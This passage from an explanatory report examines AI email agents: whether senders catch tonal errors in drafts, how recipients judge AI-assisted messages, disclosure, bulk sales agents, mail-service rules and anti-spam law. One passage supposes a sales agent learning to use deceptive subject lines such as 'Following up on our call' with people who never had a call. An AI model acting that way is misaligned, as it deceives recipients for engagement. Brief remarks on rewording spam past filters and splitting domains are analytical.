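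The argument for drafts relies on users noticing errors of tone as well as wrong facts. Testing whether they notice a wrong tone is harder because there is often no agreed correct answer. A tester can check a price against the September thread, but nothing in the mailbox shows whether an apology is excessive. One client may find it polite, and another may read it as an admission of fault.

### How researchers judge tone

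Some researchers ask experts to compare drafts with professional guidelines. Others ask writers whether a draft sounds like them, ask strangers what impression it gives of the writer, or use software to measure how closely the draft matches the writer's other texts. None of these methods involves asking the person who would receive the email, whose opinion matters most.

In *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025), two doctors reviewed 201 AI-drafted replies to real messages from primary care patients. They used a framework that medical schools teach for talking to patients, and assessed how well each draft built rapport, gathered and gave information, arranged next steps and responded to emotion.

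The drafts were good at courtesy. The doctors praised rapport-building in 87 drafts and criticised it in 35, for example where a generic "I understand you are seeking" didn't suit the patient's message. The drafts were worse at responding to emotion, which came up less often. Nine handled it well, and 17 handled it inadequately or not at all. In one case, a patient described a long emotional history with a condition, and the reply didn't mention it. A polite opening could make such a reply seem considerate to someone reading quickly.

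Even these two doctors often disagreed. They assessed half of the drafts together to settle their definitions, then assessed the rest separately. Their agreement on the second half was only 0.55 to 0.59, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They found at least one weakness in 73% of the drafts, but said they would use about 57% of the replies to general messages and 45% of those to clerical ones. A sender can evidently notice a weakness and still use the draft. The drafts came from GPT-3.5, a much older model than today's, so drafts from current tools probably have fewer of these weaknesses.

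### Telling the agent what tone to use

Users could prevent some tonal errors by describing the tone they want, but many find this hard. In *PersonaMail* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), eight regular email users used existing AI tools to write 24 difficult messages, such as requests for a raise. Some wrote long prompts about their relationship with the recipient but still left out important details. One called the recipient a "best friend" without explaining the history that made them close. Others typed a single word such as "polite" and got drafts that didn't match what they meant. Seven of the eight found ready-made tone categories too rigid or not expressive enough.

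Fixing a draft was also awkward. The tools could regenerate the whole email or let the user change individual words, but people wanted to adjust one part at a time. One participant wanted to express frustration, sadness and apology in different parts of the email and check each separately.

Yao and colleagues built a tool to help with both problems. Before it drafts a message, it prompts the user to consider factors such as familiarity, status and which emotions to avoid provoking. It then divides the draft into parts, such as the greeting, the reason and the closing, and offers alternatives for each. For example, someone cancelling a dinner could switch from a vague reason to a full explanation, and the tool would update the text.

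Sixteen people tried this tool after writing an email with Gemini and Gmail. They considered about 11 factors with the tool, compared with fewer than three in their own prompts. They rated its first drafts 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for Gemini's. The first email took nearly 18 minutes with the tool, compared with about 15 with Gemini and Gmail. Later, similar emails took about nine minutes because people could reuse their earlier choices.

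Everyone used Gemini first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The writers also rated their own emails, giving the final versions an average of 6.9 out of 7, and no recipient rated them. The study therefore shows that people were happier with their emails, but not whether they had overlooked a tonal error. Nobody wrote an email unaided for comparison, so it's unclear whether starting from a draft saved effort.

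### What senders approve

The largest relevant experiment used political opinions, not email. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 people in the UK to write paragraphs about political issues, then edit AI versions until the text reflected their views. The writers changed only 23% of the AI paragraphs. About 10,000 other people, who weren't told that AI was involved, then rated both versions.

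On 100-point scales, the AI versions made the same writers seem 9.6 points more optimistic, 7.8 points more confident, 4.5 points friendlier and slightly less angry. Writers said they disliked the idea of AI changing how their emotions came across, but they preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63% of cases.

In a follow-up experiment, some writers had to acknowledge a notice about such changes before they edited, but they edited no more often than writers who saw no notice. A "check the tone" reminder under an email draft would probably do little either. Röttger and colleagues halved one effect, the exaggeration of writers' opinions, by having software choose among several AI versions. But writers then preferred the AI text less often, which gives vendors a reason not to fix the problem.

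People also seem to be poor judges of whether an edited draft sounds like them. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people edited AI drafts of texts such as wedding vows and apology letters. According to software that compares writing styles, their edits brought the drafts closer to their own styles, but the results still resembled the AI's writing more than theirs. The participants nevertheless thought the edited drafts represented their style just as well as texts they had written alone.

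Neither experiment shows people missing a tonal error, because a more cheerful paragraph isn't necessarily wrong and writers may reasonably like sounding more confident than usual. There is also evidence that senders reject some unsuitable wording. *Content-Driven Local Response* cites a study in which people found suggested email replies inappropriate for the relationship or the culture. Hu and colleagues report that clinicians in the Stanford trial named tone as one barrier to using drafts.

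The doctors in the Baltimore and Washington simulation missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts, but no study in this literature measures how often senders miss errors of tone. Researchers could measure this by asking real correspondents to mark the wording that would bother them, then checking whether the senders catch it.

Senders may often miss a wrong tone. Kruger and others, cited by Yao and colleagues, found that people overestimate how well their tone comes across in email because they "hear" their own meaning as they read. The consultant might read "I sincerely apologise" as a light courtesy and not realise that the client, who has only the words, could take it differently.

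### How an agent copies a user's style

Vendors try to avoid tonal errors by making drafts sound like the user. An agent can include some of the user's sent emails in the model's prompt as examples. A developer can also fine-tune the model (train it further) on the user's messages, or have the software save rules based on the user's edits.

*PersonaMail* includes a version of the last method. When a user changes a passage, the software prompts them for a reason and stores it with the old text, the new text, the kind of recipient and the occasion. It can then offer the same change as a one-click option in a later email. Saved changes, such as "don't be so sappy" and "remove the pleasantries", accounted for about a third of the revisions in later emails. A rule can also preserve a bad habit, and Yao and colleagues warn that if someone apologises too much to senior colleagues, the software may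 learn to do it for them.

*Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) tested how well models imitate a person's style from examples in the prompt, using samples from more than 400 people. The models came reasonably close in news and email but struggled with informal blogs and forum posts. Notes to friends may resemble forum posts more than business emails, so models could be worst at imitating a user's style in the messages where it matters most.

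*Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises another experiment, in which models learned from people's text messages and posed as them in conversations with their acquaintances. Putting examples in the prompt didn't work well, even with large models. Two of the best predictors of whether an acquaintance would detect the imitation were previous use of AI and how often the pair texted, presumably because people who text often know each other's habits.

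Copying past emails is also likely to fail in new situations, such as writing to a new correspondent, where the agent has no earlier exchange to follow. If the consultant mostly writes to close colleagues, the agent might greet a prospective client just as casually.

Bad news is difficult for an agent to draft because most people rarely send it by email. The sent folder may contain hundreds of messages ending "Speak soon!" and only two telling a supplier that they have lost a contract. In a quarrel, the agent has plenty of examples, but they differ in tone. Copying the friendly emails from before the quarrel could suggest that the user isn't taking it seriously, and copying last week's curt ones could prolong it. The user has to decide whether to make peace, which the agent can't determine from old emails.

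### A condolence email in two versions

Suppose Anna, the consultant's client, writes on Monday that her dad died on Saturday and that she can't make Thursday's meeting. The agent prepares this reply:

> Hi Anna,
>
> I hope this finds you well. I was deeply saddened to learn of the passing of your father. Please accept my heartfelt condolences. I completely understand about Thursday and would be happy to meet next Tuesday at three instead.
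>
> Best regards

The consultant once met her father at a party, and might have written:

> Anna, I'm so sorry about your dad. I still think of him at your summer party, telling everyone how to prune roses. Forget about Thursday. We can find a date when you're back, and there's no hurry.

The agent's version contains no factual error, and a consultant who checks the calendar will find that Tuesday at three is free. Its faults are of another kind:

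| In the agent's version | Why a hurried sender might miss it | What Anna might notice |
|---|---|---|
| "I hope this finds you well" | So many emails open this way that people skip it | She has just said that her dad died |
| "the passing of your father" | It is correct and polite | The consultant doesn't normally write to her like this |
| "next Tuesday at three" | The calendar confirms it | The consultant seems to expect her back at work in a week |
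| No memory of her father | Nothing on the page is wrong | The consultant met him and doesn't mention it |

Some senders would catch the first fault. One participant in Yao's study always replaced that opening with a personal greeting. The missing memory, like the missing travel costs, is harder to catch. Another client might prefer the formal version and find the story about roses too familiar, so even here the right answer depends on Anna.

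Details like the roses matter to recipients. For *Will AI Console Me when I Lose my Pet?*, Liu, Mittal and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten students about emails that included condolences for a dead pet. One said names and places showed that the sender understood. An agent with access to the consultant's old mail might find the party and add the roses itself. That would improve the email, but Anna would wrongly think the consultant had remembered her father. One of Liu's interviewees worried about taking a sentence to heart and later learning that an AI had supplied it.

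### How recipients judge AI help

According to Liu and colleagues' summary of early experiments with smart replies in chat, the suggestions made conversations more efficient and more positive, and people rated their partners more favourably. But people thought less of a partner they suspected of using the suggestions.

Liu and colleagues extended this work to whole emails. They showed 147 people the same 12 emails, all written by humans, but told some of them that an AI had helped write them or had written them itself. The label alone lowered trust. Average trust in the condolence emails was 4.59 out of 5 when people thought a human had written them and 4.18 when they thought an AI had. For product enquiries, it fell less, from 3.40 to 3.12.

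In the main experiment of *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025), 280 people read a message from a fictional friend, John. For half of them, the message ended with a line saying AI had helped write parts of it. This line lowered John's average rating for warmth from 5.6 to 4.8 out of 7 when he was thanking the reader, and from 5.8 to 4.8 when he was apologising. It made no significant difference when he was boasting or blaming the reader.

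Khadpe and colleagues conclude that people treat a message written with AI as weaker evidence of the sender's character, whether the message is kind or unkind. When asked why John had used AI, participants most often said that he needed help finding the right words, and rarely that he didn't care. On this account, AI help would do the consultant little harm in an email that confirms a meeting, because such an email gives little evidence of the consultant's character anyway. It would matter more in a condolence, which is sent almost entirely to show that the sender cares.

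The same applies to praise from a manager. In 2025 Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman surveyed 1,100 professionals about a supervisor's congratulatory email, telling them how much AI had helped with it. When AI had done little more than light editing, 83% considered the supervisor sincere, according to the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*. With heavy AI help, only 40% to 52% did. The share who found the message professional also fell, from 95% to between 69% and 73%.

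People in the survey were more lenient about their own use of AI, rating it much the same whether the help was light or heavy. A manager who asks "Would I mind sending this?" may therefore underestimate how much an employee would mind receiving it. The university also says that employees can often detect AI-written text, but the survey can't establish that because participants were told about the AI. Some even saw the prompt, according to PsyPost's *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere*.

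Recipients who aren't told about AI react very differently. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, gave 647 Americans an email from someone called Alex, such as a thank-you note to a friend or a job application. ChatGPT had generated all of the emails, but participants received different information about who wrote them:

| What people knew about the email | Average impression of Alex |
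|---|---|
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| Either Alex or an AI wrote it | 0.13 |
| An AI wrote all of it | −0.94 |

The scores combine ratings of ten traits, such as sincerity and intelligence, with zero as the average. People who knew nothing about AI involvement judged Alex just as favourably as those who believed Alex had written the email. When Zhu and Molnar raised the possibility of AI, the impression moved only part of the way towards the lowest score. If people weighed the two possibilities by how likely they seemed, the implied chance that an AI wrote the email is

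(0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94) ≈ 0.2

or about one in five. Yet 46% of the participants had themselves used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. The experiment took place in November 2024, and recipients may have become more suspicious since then.

Undisclosed AI help can make a sender seem more trustworthy. Röttger and colleagues gave 802 readers 20p each and let them send some of it to the writer of a paragraph, who would receive three times that amount and could return a share. Readers sent about 1.6p more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. The difference was largest when the AI text had most changed how the writer came across.

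So the sender risks little with most drafts as long as the tone is right. If the tone is wrong, a recipient who doesn't suspect AI will probably blame the sender. If the consultant approved a stiff draft in a hurry, Anna would conclude that the consultant is cold.

### Whether to tell the recipient

The main argument for disclosure is that recipients use a message to judge how much the sender knows and cares, so hiding the AI's part misleads them. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) argue that patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from, and that hiding the source would worsen an already unequal relationship between patients and clinicians.

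Their survey of 1,455 people, mostly patients of one American health system, suggests that disclosing AI use lowers satisfaction only slightly. Respondents rated AI-written replies 0.30 points higher than clinician-written ones on a five-point satisfaction scale. Telling them that an AI rather than a clinician had written a reply lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points, regardless of who had actually written it. That is much milder than the reaction to Alex, perhaps because patients mainly want an answer, while a thank-you note is mostly about the person sending it.

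One argument against disclosure is that it penalises honest senders, since recipients rarely suspect those who don't disclose. Cavalier and colleagues also cite the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, who argues that a bare notice means little to patients and a full explanation may overwhelm them. People have also long accepted sentiments that somebody else wrote. Everyday Sociology Blog's *When Is Emotion "Real"?* (2026) points out that many people sign and send sympathy cards with printed messages by strangers. However, anyone who opens a card can see that the words are printed, whereas Anna has no such clue when she reads an email in the consultant's own style.

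A notice that AI was used is more useful if it specifies what the AI did. Zhu and Molnar cite a study in which AI help made apologies seem less sincere, but the effect was smaller when the AI had only translated them or corrected the grammar. "Written with AI" could describe a message with corrected grammar or one the sender never read. When Cavalier's respondents ranked five possible notices, 33% put "written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools" first, more than chose any other. That wording is reassuring, but it would be misleading if Dr. T. had only pressed send.

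For a meeting confirmation, it hardly matters whether the email includes a notice that the agent drafted it, because Anna learns the time either way. In the condolence email, a notice would take away much of the comfort, but leaving it out would mislead her about the effort behind the message. The consultant can avoid both problems by deleting the draft and writing three sentences without the agent.

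## Sales agents that write and send email in bulk

An autonomous sales agent writes to people who have never written to its user. It finds likely buyers, writes a different email for each, sends it and follows up until someone agrees to a call. The consultant's inbox agent only replies to incoming messages, so the number of emails it drafts is roughly proportional to the number the consultant receives. A sales agent doesn't have this limit, and at the volumes vendors advertise, nobody could read every draft.

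### From a company's website to a booked call

Artisan's *Ava the Sales Rep* describes a typical product. A new customer sets up Ava in a ten-minute conversation, and Ava also copies material from the customer's website and builds a store of facts to use in emails. Ava then picks prospects from a database of more than 270 million contacts, gathers dozens of details about each one, and writes and sends thousands of tailored emails.

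Suppose a firm that sells invoicing software tells one of these agents to find small businesses that bill by the day. The agent finds the consultant, whose website lists a day rate and who recently complained online about late payers. It sends an email that opens with a line about late payment, describes the product and asks for a fifteen-minute call on Thursday. If the consultant doesn't answer, the agent sends a second email with a different pitch a few days later, and perhaps a third. It answers any questions the consultant asks. Once the consultant shows interest, it offers times from a salesperson's calendar and books the call.

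The firm's staff choose the target customers at the beginning and take the call at the end. In between, the software decides whether to write, whom to write to, what to say and when to send it. Switching on the campaign in effect gives the software standing permission to email thousands of strangers.

A mistake in the store of facts can also spread to many emails, unlike a mistake in one reply. If the firm's website still lists a feature that the firm dropped in the spring, the agent may promise that feature to everyone it emails. The consultant's client could compare a wrong price with earlier emails, but a stranger has nothing to compare the promise with.

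### Reading 2,000 messages a day

If the agent sends 2,000 messages a day and a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each, the review takes about 11 hours a day. Twenty seconds is enough to read a short email but not to check whether the consultant really complained about late payers. At two minutes each, the firm would need eight or nine full-time reviewers, which would cancel most of the saving.

The firm could read a sample instead. A hundred messages would take 33 minutes. Suppose 20 of the day's 2,000 contain a false statement about the person they are addressed to. Each has a 5% chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample includes at least one is

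1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

if the reviewer recognises every error. With the two-thirds miss rate of the doctors in the Baltimore and Washington simulation, the chance of catching even one falls to about 29%. Sampling works much better for the dropped feature, because a mistake that appears in every email will also be in the first one the reviewer opens. It is therefore a reasonable check on the sales pitch and a poor one on what the agent says about individuals.

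### How mail services judge a sender

Because senders read so little of this mail, the recipients' mail services do much of the checking. They determine a sender's deliverability, which is how reliably its mail reaches inboxes instead of being rejected or filed as spam.

A mail service first establishes which domain (the part of an address after the @) is responsible for a message. Three standards work together:

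- SPF lets a domain's owner publish a list of servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them.
- DKIM adds a cryptographic signature. The receiving server checks it against a key that the domain has published, which also shows whether anyone changed the signed content on the way.
- DMARC connects those checks to the address the recipient sees. A spammer could pass SPF and DKIM for its own domain while showing a bank's address in the From line, so DMARC requires at least one of the two to match the From domain. The domain's owner also publishes what receivers should do with mail that fails.

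The invoicing firm can pass all three and still send mail that nobody wants. To detect unwanted mail, mail services look at how many recipients report a message as spam and at the sender's reputation. Yahoo's *FAQs* list the reputation of the sending address, domain, network and any web links among the factors it considers.

Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* sets the most detailed rules for bulk senders. Microsoft's rules are in *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* and *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*. Yahoo's complaint limit comes from Palisade's *Yahoo bulk sender requirements*, a vendor's summary last checked against Yahoo's rules in July 2026.

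| | Google | Yahoo | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is a bulk sender | About 5,000 messages or more in 24 hours to personal Gmail accounts | "A significant volume", with no number | About 5,000 messages or more a day to Outlook.com and other consumer accounts |
| Authentication | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC |
| Complaint rate | Below 0.1%, never 0.3% or more | 0.3% limit | No figure in these rules |
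| Unsubscribing from marketing mail | One click, effective within 48 hours | One click, effective within two days | Easy to find and use |
| Possible consequences | Rejection, spam folder or no help with delivery problems | Spam folder or rejection | Junk folder, then rejection |

One-click unsubscribe requires a hidden header that lets the mail app show its own unsubscribe button. A link at the bottom of the email doesn't meet the requirement. Google doesn't reject mail just because the header is missing, but it warns that people who can't easily unsubscribe are more likely to report the mail as spam.

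The complaint limits are tight. A firm that sends 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts reaches the 0.1% limit with five spam complaints and the 0.3% limit with 15, even if every other recipient merely deletes the email. A bulk sender above 0.3% can't get Google's help with delivery problems until its rate has stayed below that level for seven consecutive days.

Spam filtering can make the complaint limit even tighter. Yahoo measures complaints against the mail that reached inboxes, according to the *Deliverability guides* from Resend, a company that sends email for developers. If a firm sends 5,000 messages and Yahoo files 2,000 as spam, nine complaints about the remaining 3,000 bring the rate to 0.3%.

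However, much sales email falls outside these rules. Google's guidelines don't apply to mail sent to Workspace accounts, which organisations use, and Microsoft's threshold counts only mail to its consumer services. An agent that writes to people at work could send 50,000 messages a day without becoming a bulk sender under either definition. Employers still filter their staff's mail, but the published complaint limits protect the consultant only at a personal address.

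Google also tells senders to email only people who have agreed to it. Google's *Top 10 Gmail sender issues* calls this particularly important when the recipient has never had email from the sender, as with every first message from a sales agent. Google's *Email sender guidelines* even suggest that senders consider dropping subscribers who don't open or read their messages. But Google doesn't list missing consent among the faults that lead to rejection. A mail service can't see whether a recipient agreed to be emailed, so it has to rely on complaints instead.

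### When every message is worded differently

Spam filters have long looked for copies to catch bulk mail. A filter reduces each email to a short code, or fingerprint, that stays much the same if only a name changes. When several people report an email, the filter can find others with a matching fingerprint and move them to spam too.

A sales agent weakens filters that match new email against reported spam, because its messages share so little text. If a consultant gets an email about late payers and an architect gets one about the cost of a new office, the consultant's report gives the filter little wording to match against the architect's email. Older filters that score words typical of spam are also weaker, because a language model can reword spam to get much of it past them for a fraction of a cent per message.

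The emails still share other features, such as the sending domain, the servers and the link to the booking page. The rules that Google and Yahoo began enforcing in February 2024, and Microsoft in May 2025, rely on this kind of evidence and on complaints. They apply whether an email is one of 5,000 copies or unique, and they take effect before any agent on the recipient's side screens what gets through.

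Senders can respond by spreading their mail over more domains. Google counts messages by primary domain, so a firm that splits 6,000 messages a day among three domains can stay under the 5,000 threshold on each. Google enforces its rules faster for new bulk-sending domains. Yahoo's rules are harder to work around because it names no threshold and considers all the information it has, including content and sending addresses. Yahoo also warns that a sudden jump in volume can look like a hacked account.

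#### How much spam AI writes

The best-known measurement comes from *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), by the email security company Barracuda. Barracuda and researchers at Columbia and the University of Chicago studied unsolicited and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. They trained software to recognise AI-written text and tested it on emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. People had almost certainly written those emails, so the researchers could use them to estimate how often the software mistook human writing for AI writing.

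By April 2025, AI was writing 51% of the spam in the data, but only 14% of the emails that impersonate a business contact to obtain a payment. These attacks usually target one senior person, so the attacker gains less from writing thousands of messages easily.

The AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical mistakes than the others, but conveyed no more urgency. Some were reworded versions of the same message, and Barracuda thinks attackers were testing which wording got past filters and won more clicks. Marketers have long tested their emails this way.

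The 51% is a share of spam, so it doesn't show that people received more spam. The total could have stayed the same if spammers only replaced their old templates with AI text. The figure also covers only mail that Barracuda had identified as unwanted, so it would miss messages reworded well enough to pass as ordinary. Models have become cheaper and better since April 2025, so the share is probably higher now.

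### How often people answer

Independent experiments suggest that AI can write marketing email about as well as people can and that tailoring makes a large difference, but neither result comes from sales email to strangers.

Jean-Pierre Dubé and Ariel Xu compared promotional emails written by AI with those written by staff at Wine Access, an online wine shop. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where both work, the three randomised trials lasted two weeks each and drew on 27,500 subscribers. Chicago Booth's *Is Email Marketing About to Be Automated* reports that in one trial, a model trained on five years of the shop's most successful emails performed about as well as the staff, at far lower cost. But these customers had signed up for wine offers, while a sales agent has to win over people who don't know the sender.

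*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* tested personalized phishing emails on 7,700 people. Its software searched the web for each person's email address and used what it found to write a deceptive email tailored to them. The tailored emails drew almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. Generic emails did equally well whether a person or a model wrote them, so the gain came from the personal details rather than better prose. Sales agents collect personal details in much the same way, but clicking a link takes less commitment than agreeing to a call.

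#### Figures from companies that sell outreach

Most figures on sales email come from companies with a commercial interest in the results, and the figures conflict. In TechIntelPro's *AI-Personalized Cold Emails Achieve 3.2% Reply Rate, 2-3x Industry Average* (2026), a press release, the outreach company LeadHaste says 3.2% of its AI-personalised emails got a positive reply, compared with an industry average of 1% to 1.5% for templates. Because this compares one company's campaigns with an industry average, better contact lists could explain the difference as easily as better writing.

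Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency, reports the opposite result from 100,000 emails matched on features such as the type of recipient and the age of the sending domain. People replied to 4.1% of the AI-written emails and 5.2% of those written by humans. The AI-written emails were also flagged as spam more often, at 8% compared with 3%. Something Inc. points out that the agency combined data from several outreach platforms instead of running a controlled experiment. Both spam figures are at least ten times Google's 0.3% limit for spam complaints, so they probably include filtering by software as well as complaints from recipients.

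Pin, which sells recruiting software, found that first emails typed by recruiters drew about 2.5 times as many replies per email as AI-written ones. But 800 times as many AI-written emails were sent, so they must have produced about 320 times as many replies in total. Recruiters may also reserve typed emails for the candidates they want most, which would make typing look more effective than it is.

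Saleshandy, which sells software for this kind of email, gives enough detail to show why firms might leave people out. It sent 12,000 emails in three ways. The last three rows below follow from its totals:

| | AI alone | People alone | AI and people together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 5,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Reply rate | 4.1% | 10.4% | 14.7% |
| Meetings booked | 35 | 44 | 160 |
| Emails sent per meeting | 143 | 45 | 31 |
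| Cost per meeting | $6 | $180 to $205 | $25 |
| Spam flags per meeting | 11 | 1.3 | 1 |

AI alone did worst on every measure except cost. Adding people produced more than four times as many meetings from the same number of emails, but each meeting cost four times as much. For the $4,000 spent on the combined method, a firm could send 100,000 emails with AI alone. At the same rates, those emails would lead to 700 meetings instead of 160, and 7,800 spam flags instead of 155.

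Even the combined method can't have involved much reading, because one salesperson spent about three days on 5,000 emails, or roughly 17 seconds per email in eight-hour days. The salesperson probably contributed mostly by choosing groups of prospects and improving the text that many emails shared. If so, the result supports having a person shape a campaign but provides little evidence about having them approve each message.

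### 11x, Artisan and Air AI

The startup 11x sells a sales agent named Alice. In *Investing in 11x*, a post announcing its investment, the venture capital firm a16z wrote that Alice had three times the response rate of human sales staff and that 11x's products "actually work". a16z led one of 11x's funding rounds, so it has a financial interest in the company's success.

The company later faced allegations that it had claimed customers it didn't have, according to Wilkins's Futurism article *Startup Reportedly Claimed Fake Clients as Its AI-Powered Sales Bot Flailed*. The article's subheading includes the quote "The products barely worked." These are allegations and don't include a measured response rate, but they are a good reason to want evidence for the threefold figure that is independent of 11x.

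LinkedIn temporarily banned Artisan in December 2025. According to *LinkedIn's AI Paradox* (2026), LinkedIn objected to Artisan's use of LinkedIn's name on its website and to data brokers that had scraped LinkedIn's pages. LinkedIn let the company back after two weeks of negotiations and corrective measures. Neither objection concerned who wrote the messages or whether anyone had read them before they were sent. The data still matters to a sales agent, because without details about each prospect it can only send generic mail.

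The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, accused Air AI of making false claims about its services, customers' likely earnings and refunds. The company had advertised phone agents that would replace existing or future sales staff and sound "like a REAL human", according to DLA Piper's *FTC's latest AI washing case* (2025). MLex's *Air AI, owners settle with US FTC over allegedly deceptive practices* (2026) reports a settlement, announced on 24 March, that bans the company from marketing business opportunities and includes an $18 million judgment, largely suspended because the defendants can't pay. The FTC was protecting the entrepreneurs who bought the agents, and its case was not based on unwanted messages to the people those agents contacted.

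### What the law asks of the sender

The main anti-spam laws in the United States, the EU, the UK and Canada regulate a message according to its purpose, who sends it and whether the recipient has agreed or objected. None has a separate rule for email that software wrote.

#### The United States

American federal law lets a business email strangers until they ask it to stop. According to the FTC's guide, the CAN-SPAM Act covers every commercial message, even a single one, including email between businesses. The sender must give accurate names and addresses in the headers, write an honest subject line, disclose that the message is an advertisement, include a postal address and explain how to opt out. It must act on an opt-out within ten business days, much longer than Google's 48 hours.

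An agent can break these rules in ways that are hard to see in any one draft. If the consultant answers "not for me, please don't write again", the agent has to recognise that as an opt-out and still apply it six months later, when the consultant's name comes up in the database for a new campaign. A model that learns which subject lines get emails opened may also start using "Following up on our call" with people who never had a call, because it works well on them.

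The company whose product an email promotes and the company that sends it may both be liable for up to $53,088 per email, so a firm can't avoid responsibility by blaming its vendor. Federal action is rare, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Gets Record Penalty in CAN-SPAM Enforcement Action* notes. The record penalty is $2.95 million, against the security camera maker Verkada in August 2024, according to Adaptive Security's *CAN-SPAM Act Requirements* (2026). That equals the current maximum penalty for about 56 emails, which the invoicing firm's agent would send in under an hour.

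Private lawsuits under state law may be the bigger risk. *Report as Spam* (2025), by the law firm Crowell, describes more than 20 complaints filed in California within 15 months. The plaintiffs want $1,000 for each email and argue that a company is liable for spam that benefits it, regardless of who sent it or whether anyone intended to break the law. If courts accept that argument, companies will not escape liability by showing that an agent wrote the email. A company can reduce the damages to $100 per email by showing that it had careful procedures to prevent unlawful messages, so companies have a financial reason to adopt and document such procedures.

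Washington State's Supreme Court held in *Brown v. Old Navy* that false information in a subject line can break the state's law even if the recipient can tell that the email is an advertisement. An agent that puts "Only two places left" in 2,000 subject lines a day, without knowing how many places are left, could create many violations.

#### The EU, the UK and Canada

The EU's ePrivacy Directive generally requires consent before a business sends marketing email to an individual. A firm may email its own customers about similar products if it gave them a chance to refuse. Member states have more freedom over marketing email to businesses. Germany generally requires consent for this as well, while France lets firms email people about matters relevant to their jobs unless they object.

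The General Data Protection Regulation adds duties for senders, including when they email named people at work. Anyone can object to the use of their data for direct marketing, and the sender must then stop. A firm that got the data from somewhere else must also tell the person where it came from, at the latest when it first writes to them, which few personalized sales emails do.

Under the UK's Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations, a firm needs consent to email a sales pitch to a sole trader, who counts as an individual, but not to a limited company. If the consultant is self-employed, the invoicing firm needs consent to send its pitch. It could send the same email without consent to the consultant's client, who works for a company, though the client could still object. An agent therefore needs data on how each business is registered, which a contact database may not include.

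Canada's anti-spam law requires consent, but it may be implied, for example by a recent purchase. Publishing a business address can also imply consent, as long as the person hasn't asked there not to receive marketing and the message relates to their work. The sender must prove it had consent, and penalties for companies can reach 10 million Canadian dollars. An agent that finds addresses on public websites could meet the published-address rule if it records where it found each one and judges relevance correctly.

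The EU's AI Act, though not an anti-spam law, is the exception to the rule that it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote the email. It requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. An agent that answers the consultant's questions about invoicing software is plausibly such a system. It is less clear whether a single sales email that gets no reply counts as interacting.

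### Would better targeting mean less unwanted mail?

Sales agents could reduce unwanted email, and complaints to the firm, if they chose recipients well. A salesperson with a bought list and a template has little reason to leave anyone out, because checking whether a business needs the product takes longer than sending the email. An agent can read a prospect's website in seconds, so it could skip an architect who has just praised a rival product and write only to people who clearly have a problem the product could solve.

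The argument is sound for each message, but it doesn't show whether the total number of unwanted emails would fall. Suppose a salesperson sends 100 emails a day and 80 are unwanted. An agent that sends 2,000 a day would have to keep the unwanted share below 4% to bother fewer people. Even Saleshandy's best method got positive replies from 7.3% of recipients. Some of the others may not have minded the email, but it is hard to believe that nearly all of them wanted it.

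Pin's reply rate held steady while the volume of AI-written email grew more than a hundredfold. Pin presents this as good news, and the quality of each message evidently didn't collapse. But the number of unanswered emails also grew more than a hundredfold.

A higher reply rate also doesn't prove that people wanted the message. In the phishing experiment, personal details almost tripled clicks on emails that didn't benefit the recipient. An agent that mentions the consultant's late payers may get a reply because the product would help, or because the email looks as if somebody took the trouble to write it.

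The low cost of sending also discourages restraint. At Saleshandy's $200 for 5,000 emails, each costs four cents. If a booked call is worth $100 to a firm, the firm profits on average from emailing anyone with more than a 1 in 2,500 chance of booking one. Even an agent that estimated those chances perfectly would recommend emailing people who were almost certain to say no. Complaint limits change that calculation because a few annoyed recipients can affect delivery to everyone else. The limits give firms a strong reason to target well when they write to personal accounts, but a weaker one when they write to work addresses.

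A cap on volume would do more than better targeting alone. If the invoicing firm limited its agent to the 50 best prospects a day, a person could read every draft in 17 minutes and look up the doubtful ones. At the rate Saleshandy reports for AI and people together, those emails would bring one or two meetings a day. Sending 2,000 by AI alone would bring 14, so the firm has little reason to adopt the cap unless mail services or the law penalize it for sending the other 1,950.

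## Email exchanges with an AI agent at each end

A client who writes to the consultant may have an inbox agent too. Software can then write, sort and summarise the messages on both sides, and sometimes send them. The argument for drafts holds up differently in each of four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Example | Premise that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides draft with AI, and people send | The consultant and the client each check a draft | None outright, but errors become harder to notice |
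| One side sends unattended | The client's agent proposes times by itself, and the consultant checks a draft | "Nothing leaves until the person acts" fails for the client |
| Both sides send unattended | The two agents settle a date alone | The same premise fails for both, and nobody reads or notices anything before it goes |
| An agent writes from its own address | A scheduling agent joins a team's email thread | The same premise usually fails, and it may be unclear whose approval would count |

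When a person sends the emails at each end, the client normally acts as a second reader. If the consultant overlooks an old price of £4,800 in a draft, the client may remember that her colleague agreed to £5,200. If each of them independently misses 70% of errors, 49% get past both. But if the client reads only the summary "price confirmed", she can't make that check, and 70% get through. The client's agent may also repeat the £4,800 in its reply. The consultant then sees the wrong price in two recent emails, which makes it seem better supported.

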